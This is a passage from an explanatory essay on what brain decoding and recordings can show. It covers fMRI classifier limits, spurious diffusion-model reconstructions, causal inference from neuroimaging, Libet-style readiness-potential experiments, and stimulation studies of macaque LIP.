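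Motion is a harder case for the dictum. Most neurons in V5/MT+, the human counterpart of the monkey's motion area MT, respond selectively to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in a 2009 experiment by Seymour and colleagues, classifiers were right 86% of the time using activity from V1 and only 65% using activity from V5/MT+. Later work found a bias towards certain directions in the responses of V1 and its neighbours, but not in V5/MT+, which appears to explain the difference. Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that V1 is more specialised for motion. The dictum does not hold even if researchers apply it only to the regions where decoding works best.

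Classifiers can also miss information that the brain encodes. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in a set of macaque brain areas that respond to faces. The monkeys looked at pictures of five men, according to Discover's *Single unit recordings reveal limitations of fMRI MVPA*. In every area, classifiers trained on the fMRI data could decode which way a face was pointing, consistent with the single-neuron recordings. Neurons in the areas nearest the front of the brain also carried very strong information about whose face it was, but the fMRI classifiers could not recover it there.

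The likely reason is that neurons responding to the same person do not cluster enough for one voxel to respond differently from the next, so averaging removes the differences. The result is especially clear in area AL, where neurons encode both direction and identity but fMRI reveals only direction. Better scanners may reduce the problem. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) used high-resolution fMRI to distinguish human responses to individual face images in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, though not in the fusiform face area. Given the macaque results, their failure in the fusiform face area is poor evidence that the area carries no information about individual faces.

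### Does it help if the pattern predicts behaviour?

If a pattern of brain activity is stronger when people answer correctly, that suggests the brain is using it. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task* (2007), while people discriminated between shapes. Activity patterns differed between categories of shape in both the retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds to objects. The patterns were stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones in the LOC, but not in the retinotopic cortex.

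De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that a pattern an experimenter can decode holds potential information. It holds actual information for the brain only if other parts of the cortex receive the pattern and respond to differences in it. They discuss the experiment by Williams and her colleagues as one way to test for this, and its results make the LOC a better candidate than the retinotopic cortex for holding information the brain uses. But a common cause could explain the link between the LOC and correct answers. Close attention, for instance, might sharpen the pattern in the LOC and separately improve the answer.

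Ritchie and his co-authors also argue that even a causal link between neural activity and behaviour would not show that the brain uses the information decoded from that activity. In one experiment, activity in V1 predicted whether people were seeing a visual illusion, and in another, the effects of expectation on V1 predicted how well people did at a task. V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. It can affect what a person reports because later areas work on its output, much as the quality of a photograph affects whether a viewer can name the person in it. Information about an object's category may be present in V1 in some scrambled form, and may correlate with correct answers, even if no part of the brain reads the category from V1.

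Some researchers propose looking at the structure of the activity as well as at whether a classifier can decode it. Psychologists have long modelled people's judgements with a psychological space, in which each stimulus is a point and similar stimuli lie close together. Researchers can build a matching space from brain activity by measuring how much the patterns for each pair of stimuli differ. If the neural space has the same structure as the psychological one, and a psychological model applied to the neural space predicts what people do, this is better evidence than successful decoding alone that the brain uses the activity in the way the model describes.

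Ritchie and his co-authors give two examples. Sha and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pictures of animals and objects, and compared the ratings with fMRI patterns across the brain. Where the two agreed, a single scale from less to more animate accounted best for the patterns, rather than a sharp division between living and non-living things. In the other example, Carlson and Ritchie measured how far each pattern lay from a classifier's boundary between two categories. Under signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, cases close to the boundary are hard and should take longer. People did respond more slowly in those cases.

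A voxel artefact would be unlikely to reproduce the order in which people find pictures easy or hard, so this is clearly better evidence than classifier accuracy. But both spaces might simply reflect how physically similar the stimuli are. To guard against this, Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008), in *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, measured how much each pair of unfamiliar shapes differed physically, how readily people confused them, and how much the LOC patterns for the two shapes differed.

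Information in a usable format may still go unused. An area that received a copy of the relevant signals and passed nothing on would have the same geometry and predict the same reaction times. Ritchie and his co-authors think it implausible that the information in such studies is in an unusable format, but they concede that the results they describe are not enough to establish what the brain represents.

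### Is there a fact about what a pattern represents?

The philosopher Frances Egan would question the whole dispute. A pattern in the fusiform gyrus that varies with faces also varies with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. Egan thinks scientists say the pattern represents faces because this tells readers why the research matters. In her view, talk of content is a helpful gloss but not part of the real explanation, which consists of the mathematical function the neurons compute, how they compute it, and what their activity reliably varies with.

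Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the notion of representational content and accepts two demanding conditions that Egan sets. First, a change in what a state represents must make a difference to the system itself. Heemskerk takes this to mean that the change must affect how well the system does something, such as recognising faces, or how it does it. Second, something other than scientists' convenience must determine the content. He argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao satisfies both conditions. In that case, what a state can represent depends on what the cells encode and on what the system itself can discriminate and decode.

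A realist of this kind does not need the decoder's dictum and has some reason to reject it. If decoding by the brain helps to determine content, a classifier is useful only to the extent that it detects the same differences as the brain. For example, a pattern might literally represent a face, while a classifier recognised the same picture from the brightness of its background.

### Turning brain activity into pictures

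Some systems produce a whole picture of what a person saw. They first translate brain activity into features, the numbers an artificial network uses to describe an image, and a generator then turns the features into a picture. Many recent systems use a diffusion model as the generator, which starts with random noise and changes it step by step into a realistic image that fits a description. These models have learned from very large collections of pictures what the world tends to look like, so they can supply detail that the brain recording lacks.

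Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced striking results with the Natural Scene Dataset, which contains about 30,000 fMRI samples per person. When the researchers repeated the work, Brain-Diffuser again captured most of the layout and subject matter of the test pictures. They then tried both systems on another dataset, Deeprecon, in which the training and test pictures come from separate categories. The output still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. When people had been looking at simple geometric shapes, the systems generated realistic images very different from the shapes.

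The researchers also ran StableDiffusionReconstruction on data in which they had shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed any connection between the activity and what the person had seen. They generated five images for each picture and kept the one that most resembled it, as the original study had done. Some of the results were convincing. The Brain-Diffuser study had not selected its images this way, so this particular criticism doesn't apply to it.

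This could happen partly because the pictures in the Natural Scene Dataset lack variety. They fall into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and most test pictures closely resemble some of the training pictures. A system can therefore do well by identifying the cluster and using the generator to produce a typical example. To see whether Brain-Diffuser did more than this, Shirakawa and his co-authors compared the features it predicted for each test picture with the true features of that picture and of 8,859 training pictures. The correct picture was almost never the closest match. Features from an older system, iCNN, did moderately well on the same test.

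They also removed whole clusters from training. Without any skiing pictures to learn from, for example, the translator tended to place skiing pictures in other clusters. For many of the removed clusters, it never chose the correct one, although guessing among 40 would be right 2.5% of the time. A widely used score still remained above chance in many of these cases. The score is how often the predicted features are closer to the correct picture than to another test picture chosen at random, so guessing gives 50%. A system that mistook skiing for surfing could score well, because a picture of surfing is more like a picture of skiing than a picture of food is.

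The mathematics of the translation step limits what it can produce. Both systems use linear regression, usually with a penalty on large weights. If y₁ to y_n are the features of the training pictures, the prediction for new brain activity is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_ny_n,

where the numbers m₁ to m_n depend on how the new activity relates to the activity recorded in training. Every prediction is thus a mixture of the features in the training set. If those features vary in only a few ways, the predictions can vary only in those ways, however unusual the picture that the person sees. Shirakawa and his co-authors call this output dimension collapse.

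Even when the researchers gave the generator the true features of a picture, as if the brain reading had been perfect, its output usually showed the same sort of scene but did not look like the original. They suggest that the realistic reconstructions may be mostly a blend of classification into familiar categories and invention by the diffusion model.

Reconstruction can do better than this when the training data cover the possibilities. Miyawaki and colleagues showed people 400 random patterns of light and dark squares on a 10 × 10 grid and trained separate decoders for different parts of the grid. The combined decoders could produce crude versions of crosses and letters that had not been in the training set. The grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so the content of these pictures must have come from the brain and not from a short list of familiar patterns.

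### Imagined pictures

Reconstructing what a person imagines is harder, because the signal is weaker and nobody else can see the original. Zhang and his co-authors compared published results in which human judges chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%. MindEye2, a system trained on what people saw, scored 90.56% for complex scenes people were viewing and 64.83% for scenes they imagined. For simple shapes, its score fell from 75.54% to 50.21%. The figures come from more than one study, so small differences between systems mean little, but the drop to chance for simple shapes is large enough to take seriously.

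MIRAGE, which uses a simpler linear translation step, lost only 5.9 percentage points between seen and imagined pictures. Its test also used a better control, in which the wrong option in each choice was a picture the system had generated from random brain patterns. Both options benefited equally from the generator, so a preference for the right one had to come from the brain data. When people imagined pictures instead of seeing them, MIRAGE kept 83% of its advantage over chance as measured by the judges' choices, but only 47% as measured by the correlation between pixels. The judges may have been responding mainly to the subject of the picture, which survives in imagination better than the details do.

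Zhang and his co-authors found imagery reconstructions that could be scored against a picture, but in all of them the person was recalling a picture they had already seen. There is no comparable test yet for a scene that someone has made up. Zhang and his co-authors also listed ten things that such studies should report, and none of the ten studies they checked reported all of them in a form that readers could verify.

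### How much evidence is a convincing output?

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies to decoded output the same Bayes factor that measures the strength of a reverse inference. This factor is the probability of a convincing output when the system has read the brain correctly, divided by the probability of one when it has not. Better generators raise the second probability because they make convincing pictures whatever the input.

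Suppose a system always produces one of 40 kinds of picture, and a viewer is convinced if the kind is right. A system that ignored the brain and chose at random would convince the viewer one time in 40. If a system that does read the brain succeeds 90% of the time, a single success favors brain reading over chance by a Bayes factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.025 = 36. A viewer who thought the system had picked its picture from a million possibilities would put the Bayes factor at 900,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the logarithm of the ratio between the two Bayes factors phantom evidence. Sharper images increase it because they suggest more possibilities without increasing what the system can distinguish.

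Selection weakens the evidence further. If researchers generate five independent images and show only the best, a system that ignores the brain will convince the viewer with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. The Bayes factor then cannot exceed about 8.

Researchers can reasonably use what a generator has learned about the world. If a recording shows a person, a board and a lot of blue, a surfer on a wave is a sensible guess and will often be right. But the wave is then inferred from what surfing usually looks like, so it isn't evidence about the brain. To measure how much the brain recordings contribute, researchers can run the whole procedure, including any selection, on shuffled recordings and see how much worse the results become.

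Systems that turn brain activity into text raise the same problem when a language model writes the sentences. The model can produce fluent prose from a few doubtful words, or from none, so fluency does not show how much information came from the recording. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Ritchie and his co-authors point out that engineers who use decoding to control a cursor or an artificial limb draw no conclusions about how the brain works. A paralysed person using a speech device can check whether the words on the screen are the intended ones, and may not mind if software supplied half of them. An investigator using a similar device on an unwilling suspect could not check the words in this way.

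Even accurate decoding with good controls may not reveal what a person experiences. People with aphantasia cannot form mental images at will. In one experiment that Zhang and his co-authors describe, classifiers could decode from V1 what these people were trying to imagine, even though they reported no image of it. Classifiers could do the same for people with ordinary imagery, but the groups differed when the classifiers had to generalise between seeing and imagining. Accuracy was then 43.9% for people with ordinary imagery and 26.2% for people with aphantasia, which was not reliably better than chance.

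## What can recordings alone show about the causes of behaviour?

Successful decoding does not show whether the decoded activity contributes to what a person does. Researchers can test this directly by silencing or stimulating the activity, but they can seldom do so in healthy people, so they often try to draw causal conclusions from recordings. This is sometimes possible because different causal arrangements produce different patterns of correlation.

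### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, used such graphs to work out which causal claims a brain recording can support. They use "cause" in the interventionist sense, and most of their results rest on three arrangements:

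- Chain, A → B → C. Light on the retina excites the primary visual cortex, which excites later visual areas. Activity in the retina correlates with activity in the later areas. If this were the only route, someone who knew exactly what the primary visual cortex was doing would learn nothing more about the later areas from the retina.
- Fork, A ← B → C. The barometer needle and the storm correlate because low pressure causes both, but they do not correlate among days with the same pressure.
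- Collider, A → B ← C. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. Across all cars the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that won't start they are related, because a driver who finds petrol in the tank has reason to suspect the battery.

In both chains and forks, A and C correlate overall but not among cases with the same B, so recordings of these three variables cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. In a collider, A and C correlate only among cases with the same B, so recordings can sometimes identify one.

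Inferring causes from correlations requires two assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. Faithfulness means that the data contain no other independences, such as those that arise when two effects happen to cancel. It would fail if a neuron excited a muscle directly and inhibited it equally strongly through a second neuron, because the muscle's activity would not vary with the first neuron's even though the first neuron affects it.

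Weichwald and colleagues reply that exact cancellation is vanishingly unlikely unless some process favours it. Self-regulation may be such a process in the body, much as a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees by running the boiler harder on cold days. The indoor temperature then hardly varies with the boiler's output, although the boiler heats the house. Brains also regulate themselves, so a missing correlation is weaker evidence against a causal link than the mathematics alone implies.

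### Setting a stimulus and recording a response

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, the reverse of what a decoder does. Weichwald and colleagues test relevance differently for each kind of model. A feature of brain activity, such as the strength of a rhythm at one electrode, is relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition when considered alone. It is relevant in decoding if adding it to all the other features improves the best possible prediction of the condition.

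Recordings support different causal conclusions about stimuli and responses. An experimenter can choose a stimulus at random before the brain activity occurs, so the activity cannot have caused the stimulus and nothing else can have caused both. A response comes after the activity, but the experimenter does not set it, so an unrecorded event may have caused both.

| Result for one feature | Randomised stimulus | Recorded response |
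|---|---|---|
| Varies with the condition | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive: it may be a cause, or share a cause with the response |
| Does not vary with the condition | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Helps decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Does not help decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Varies, but does not help decoding | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Does not vary, but helps decoding | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |

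Of the four combinations of model and experiment, only an encoding model of a randomised stimulus supports a clear conclusion whether the result is positive or negative. When the experiment studies responses instead, an encoding model can rule out a candidate cause, assuming faithfulness, but can't confirm one.

The invented monkey's leaning made its neuron predict a choice that the neuron did not influence. If nobody records the common cause, the recordings may be unable to reveal the mistake. Suppose that a signal H, which nobody records, is on for a random half of the trials. A recorded signal X matches H on 90% of trials. So does the response R, and the two make their errors independently. X and R agree when both match H or both fail to:

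P(R = X) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A classifier that reads X will therefore predict the response 82% of the time. If an experimenter now forces X on, H stays as it was and R still follows H:

P(R on | do(X on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

Suppose that in one brain an unrecorded variable, H, drives both neural activity X and response R, and X has no effect on R. A second brain has no H. Its X is on for half the trials, and R copies X 82% of the time. In both brains, X and R are both on in 41% of trials, both off in 41%, and differ in 18%. Recordings of X and R are therefore not enough to distinguish the two brains, however many are made. Yet forcing X on would raise the response rate to 82% in the second brain and leave it unchanged in the first.

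If researchers also recorded H, X would add nothing to the prediction of R in the first brain, and they could conclude that X is not a direct cause of R. Weichwald and colleagues combine the two kinds of model to make this kind of inference. If a feature varies with the condition but does not help decoding, its link with the condition must be due to the other recorded features. "Direct" is relative to what the researchers measured, since there may be any number of unrecorded steps between two recorded variables joined by an arrow.

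They apply this to a review of emotional memory by Hamann, who took a correlation between two brain areas to support the view that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should correlate with memory, and the correlation should vanish among cases with the same hippocampal activity. But the same pattern would appear if the hippocampus affected both memory and the amygdala. A researcher who found it could conclude only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory, which is a much weaker claim than the review suggested.

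Weichwald and colleagues also applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of rhythms between 8 and 14 Hz from six sources in the brain. All six varied with the instruction, but only two, in the sensorimotor and occipital cortex, helped to decode it. The researchers concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of these two and affected the other four only indirectly.

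That conclusion is fragile. It relies on a failure to find something as evidence that nothing is there, and one of the four dismissed sources barely met the criterion for irrelevance (p = 0.126, with a cut-off of 0.10). The decoders were also weak for some of the men, as accuracies ranged from 53% to 84%. Because rest always came before planning within a trial, the difference between them might partly reflect recovery from the previous movement. Randomising the instruction would have ruled this out.

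### Why a large weight may mean nothing

Researchers often publish a map of the weights that a linear classifier gives to each voxel or electrode, and readers naturally take large weights to mark the places that carry the information. Haufe and colleagues showed that this can be wrong. Suppose that S is a stimulus, either +1 or −1, and that X₂ is unrelated background activity, also either +1 or −1. One electrode records only the background, X₂. Another records the two together:

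X₁ = S + X₂.

The best decoder subtracts the background, since S = X₁ − X₂, and is always right. X₂ carries no information about S on its own and helps only by removing noise from X₁, but the decoder's weights of +1 and −1 make the two electrodes look equally important. A classifier that used only X₂ would perform at chance. One that used only X₁ would be right 75% of the time, because X₁ is zero half the time and the classifier would then have to guess.

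In graph form this is the collider S → X₁ ← X₂. The opposite error occurs in a chain, S → X₁ → X₂, where X₂ may get a weight of zero even though the stimulus affects it, because X₁ already provides all the information X₂ has about the stimulus. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of interpreting such maps to strong correlations between features, noisy signals and the large number of features, all normal in brain imaging.

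As a remedy for linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed calculating each feature's covariance with the decoder's output. In the example, the output equals S, which has a covariance of 1 with X₁ and 0 with X₂, so the corrected map excludes the misleading electrode. Weichwald and colleagues point out that this converts a decoding model into an encoding model, and that the rules for encoding models then apply if the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. The corrected map then shows which features a randomised stimulus affected, but for a response it shows only possible causes.

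Todd and colleagues called features like X₂ confounds. Weichwald and colleagues think the name is unfair, because such a feature does help a decoder, and its usefulness suggests that it affects X₁ or shares a cause with it.

### The readiness potential

The best-known causal argument from recordings concerns the moment when a person decides to move. In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in the EEG that begins a second or more before a voluntary movement. In an experiment published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues compared its timing with the moment when people felt they decided to move. Participants watched a dot circling a clock face, pressed a key whenever they wanted, and then reported where the dot had been when they decided to press, according to Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback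 does not affect Libet-style intentional action*. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention.

*Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity* (Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2023) notes that many people concluded from this order of events that consciousness has no causal role in spontaneous actions. They assumed, among other things, that the start of the potential marks an unconscious decision.

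But researchers compute the potential by averaging many stretches of EEG that all end in a movement. The average shows what brain activity tends to look like before a movement, but not how often a movement follows that activity. Treating one as the other confuses two conditional probabilities, as reverse inference also does.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed how much this could matter. In their model a quantity x changes in small steps:

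change in x = (I − kx)Δt + random noise.

I is a weak, constant push that comes from knowing one is supposed to move at some point, and k is a leak that stops x from growing indefinitely. After a while, x fluctuates around I/k. The person moves when x happens to cross a threshold b, which is slightly above I/k.

Nothing in this model builds up steadily towards a movement, but the average of many runs does if one lines them up at the crossing. Because x changes slowly, it was probably already high just before it crossed. Further back it could have been anywhere. Ignoring the complication that x must not have crossed earlier, the average level t seconds before the crossing is

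I/k + (b − I/k)e^(−kt),

which is a gentle rise that steepens towards the end. If k were 0.5 per second, half the rise would come in the last 1.4 seconds. Someone who averaged the height of the sea before each wave that splashed over a wall would find a similar rise, and would be wrong to think that the sea had decided to splash.

Schurger and colleagues chose the push, the leak and the threshold to match how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same values, the model also reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). The close fit is limited evidence for the model, because many models can produce a smooth rising curve. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, acknowledge the objection that a steady build-up with a random slope would also fit both the waiting times and the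 potential.

A second experiment by Schurger and colleagues tested the idea more stringently. They added clicks at unpredictable moments and asked people to press the button as fast as possible when they heard one. If x wanders all the time, it will sometimes be near the threshold when a click arrives, and those responses should be fast. In the half-second before the click, the EEG was indeed more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict. The researchers excluded the roughly 4% of trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway, and checked that fast responses did not simply come later in the trial.

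On this account, the fluctuations help cause the movement, because they determine when it happens, but there is no decision a second beforehand. Schurger and colleagues place the commitment to move about 150 milliseconds before the button press. This is close to when people reported feeling the urge to move, on average 152 milliseconds before the press. They said they had shown only that the potential could arise this way.

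Noise alone may not explain the brain activity that precedes self-chosen actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people waiting for a visual target skip ahead whenever they liked, and in other blocks told them when to skip. The EEG became more uniform from trial to trial before self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model can account for this only by also assuming that the noise shrinks before a self-chosen action.

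### Does the early activity predict a movement?

If the early part of the potential indicated a decision, it should distinguish periods that end in a movement from periods that don't. *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* tested this with a matched control condition in which no movement followed. The slow build-up preceded movements, but classifiers could not use it to predict them. Their accuracy rose abruptly about 100 milliseconds before the movement.

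When the same researchers compared activity before a movement with an earlier baseline period, as many previous studies had done, the movement seemed predictable much sooner. This is because slow fluctuations make any two distant moments differ, and trials selected because they end in a crossing differ in a consistent direction. A classifier can detect that drift without detecting a decision. The preprint appeared in eLife with public reviews but without revision, so its claim to have settled the controversy is premature. *From intention to action*, a doctoral thesis by Jeay-Bizot (2026), draws on this and three other studies and concludes only that neuroscientists have yet to show that decisions are present in the brain before people are aware of them.

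The evidence hardest to reconcile with that conclusion concerns which action people choose. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, used fMRI while people freely pressed a left or a right button. Activity patterns in the frontopolar and parietal cortex predicted which button a person would press up to seven seconds before the person reported deciding. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, the researchers estimated that the underlying activity occurred up to ten seconds before the reported decision. Activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to organise movements, predicted when people would move up to five seconds before the reported decision, according to The Psychologist. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated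 the experiment with a more powerful scanner.

The long lead time attracted more attention than the accuracy, which was only about 60% at those early moments, compared with 50% for guessing. That gives a Bayes factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for either button, which is weaker evidence than activity in Broca's area provides for language. A slight early leaning towards one button could produce 60% accuracy even if the person had not yet decided.

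Brain activity can predict a choice without causing it if both have a common cause, a structure called a fork. People who try to choose at random tend to switch too often, so the previous choice affects the next one. If the previous choice also leaves a lingering trace in the brain, a classifier could predict the next press from that trace, even though the trace does not cause the press. Jeay-Bizot reports that when decisions felt spontaneous, earlier brain signals did not reveal which option people would choose. This counts against a hidden early choice, but it comes from one of the four studies in the thesis, not from a repeat of the fMRI experiment.

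John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher on the 2008 study, was fairly careful about what it showed. In a press release from the time, carried by the German science news service idw, he said that nobody yet knew where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a choice that these brain areas had prepared. In remarks to Wired, which Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) reproduces, he conceded that choices such as whether to buy a house are hard to study in a scanner, but thought it implausible that free will enters at the last moment.

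### How late can a person cancel a movement?

Haynes and his colleagues later tested whether people can cancel a prepared movement. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), they set up a "duel" between a person and a computer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes how ten people each faced a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point if they pressed the button with a foot while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red.

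At first the light turned red at random times, and people won about two trials in three. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier to detect an upcoming movement. When the classifier controlled the light, people won only about one trial in three. In roughly 20% of trials they pressed after the light had turned red. In another 15% their leg muscles had begun to contract, but they stopped before reaching the button.

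If the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, people almost never began to move. After that point they could not avoid starting, although they could sometimes stop halfway. The readiness potential begins more than a second before the movement, so for most of its course the person can still cancel the movement.

In some trials, the light turned red and the person did nothing. Either the person had cancelled a movement early or the classifier had raised a false alarm. To find out which, the researchers looked at a different sign of motor preparation, a drop in certain EEG rhythms. The drop appeared in these trials when the classifier had triggered the light, but not when the light had changed at random, so at least some of the trials the classifier triggered were probably real cancellations. The researchers also ran the classifier on 40% of trials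 without changing the light, and many of its predictions there came more than 200 milliseconds before the person moved.

Unlike most of the evidence in this dispute, the red light is an intervention, and it shows that the early potential isn't sufficient for a movement, though not that a person can veto an action without prompting. Libet believed in such a veto and thought it was an act of the conscious mind with no counterpart in brain activity. *Predict or classify*, a study of how aligning recordings to an event can mislead classifiers, also includes a veto in its model of action but attributes it to specific brain networks. If that is right, a conscious decision to stop has its own neural precursors, and the question about deciding to move also applies to deciding not to move.

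### From early activity to idle intentions

Suppose the readiness potential does reflect a process that causes movement, and that people become aware of an intention only later. The intention could still be a cause of the movement. The early activity might cause both the intention and the movement (a fork), or it might cause the intention, which then causes the movement (a chain). The intention comes after the early activity in both cases, so we can't tell from the timing alone which is right.

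Recordings could in principle distinguish a chain, in which early brain activity causes the intention and the intention causes the movement, from a fork, in which early activity causes both separately. Early activity would not help predict the movement in a chain once the intention was known, whereas in a fork the intention would add nothing once the early activity was known. Testing this requires trials in which people intend to move but don't, or move without intending to. Libet's analysis included only trials in which people both intended to move and moved.

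The start of the potential and the intention do vary in timing. If the first caused the second, an earlier start should go with an earlier intention, but Gavenas and colleagues cite several studies that found no such relation. By the rule for features that do not vary with a response, this is evidence against a causal link. The evidence is weak, because the potential rises so gradually that its start is hard to locate.

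Measuring the intention is harder still, because people report its time after they have moved and partly reconstruct it. *Making Sense of Consciousness Part 7* describes experiments in which a delayed video or sound made the movement seem to happen later, and people also reported deciding later. *Tuning into the brain* (2025), which reanalyses five earlier experiments, suggests that people draw on the potential when they work out what to report. It argues that the potential contributes to the report, and sometimes triggers it, but causes neither the experience of intending nor the action.

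Gavenas and colleagues tried to avoid relying on reports from memory. They asked 24 students to press a key spontaneously, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. The students then had to stop themselves from moving and say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier studies of this sort had found a build-up in the EEG before the interruption when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues analysed the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential and did not find this pattern. A build-up appeared only on trials where the tone came too late to stop the student pressing the key. When the researchers combined those trials with the "yes" trials, they reproduced the earlier result.

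This explains the conflict well, though it may not cover every earlier study. In one such study, a computer interrupted people when it detected a readiness potential, and they were then more likely to report that they had been preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suggest that people can sense the level of the fluctuating signal when asked, even though its rise does not mark the start of an intention.

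The dispute also concerns only one kind of intention. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously intended to move since they agreed to take part, long before any readiness potential began. They had only to choose the exact moment, and were instructed to have no reason for their choice. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the potential seemed to be absent before deliberated choices. If so, we can learn little from it about the decisions for which people usually hold one another responsible.

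The philosopher Adina Roskies, who wrote *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (2021) with Schurger, Hu and colleagues, told Neuroscience News in *Neuroscience Doesn’t Undermine Free Will After All* that the new interpretation undermines "all the reasons" to think that the data challenge free will. That is a fair assessment of Libet's argument, but the new interpretation does not show that conscious intentions cause actions either. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* observes, if random noise determines when the signal crosses the threshold, it is unclear what a conscious decision to move now would contribute. Philosophical arguments that experience has no effects at all do not depend on the timing of an EEG signal, so better recordings of it will not settle them.

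### Predicting differences between people

Brain-wide association studies use recordings to predict differences between people. Researchers scan a large group, measure a trait such as cognitive ability or symptoms of depression, and search the whole brain for features that correlate with it. They cannot randomly assign these features to people, so even a reliable correlation could result from a common cause such as age, illness or upbringing.

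The correlations between brain scans and traits are also small. In 2022, Scott Marek and his colleagues reported on data from about 50,000 people, and the largest correlation that held up in new data was 0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation in a trait. If both measures follow a normal distribution, guessing from the scan whether a person is above or below average on the trait would be right about 55% of the time.

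Small studies made such links look much stronger. With 25 participants, once a typical number, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, any significant positive result from a study of that size overestimates it at least fourfold. In a larger sample from the same population, the effect will then seem to have shrunk.

Accuracy can also fall for a different reason when the people, the scanner or the task changes. Varoquaux and his colleagues, for example, found that their classifiers did worse on new studies than on new people from the studies used in training. Head movement can cause this kind of drop. Restless children move more in a scanner, which distorts the images, and they may also score worse on tests of attention. A classifier could learn to predict attention from the distortion, which would not work in a laboratory that kept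 the children's heads still.

The hidden signal H gives a simple measure of the damage. X predicted the response 82% of the time because both matched H on 90% of trials. If X matches H on only 60% of trials in a new laboratory, its accuracy falls to

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

although the brain produces the response exactly as before.

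## What do silencing and stimulating a brain area show?

When recordings cannot show whether a signal drives a response, researchers can change the signal in animals and see whether the response changes. A weak electric current makes neurons near an electrode fire. The drug muscimol silences neurons for hours by activating receptors for an inhibitory transmitter. Light can silence neurons almost at once if experimenters have first made them produce a light-sensitive protein. Researchers have stimulated and silenced LIP, the parietal area whose firing predicts which way a monkey will look, and for years the results seemed to contradict each other.

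### Stimulating LIP

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) had two monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and look at one of two targets as soon as they had decided. The researchers found 24 places in LIP where neighbouring neurons responded to the same patch of space, and for each place they put one target in the matching patch. On a random half of the trials, they passed a current through an electrode there from the start of the motion until the eyes moved.

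With the current on, the monkeys chose the neurons' target a little more often, and they made that choice sooner and the opposite choice later. The researchers expressed each effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have to drift towards the neurons' target to produce the same effect.

| Effect of the current | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More looks at the neurons' target | 2.1% | 1.0% |
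| Earlier looks at the neurons' target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Later looks at the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The current never triggered an eye movement. When the monkeys only had to look at a single target, it changed their timing by about a millisecond, which could have been chance. The current therefore probably affected the decision and not the movement.

The drift-diffusion model gives an idea of how. In this model a running total x changes in small steps,

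change in x = kCΔt + random noise,

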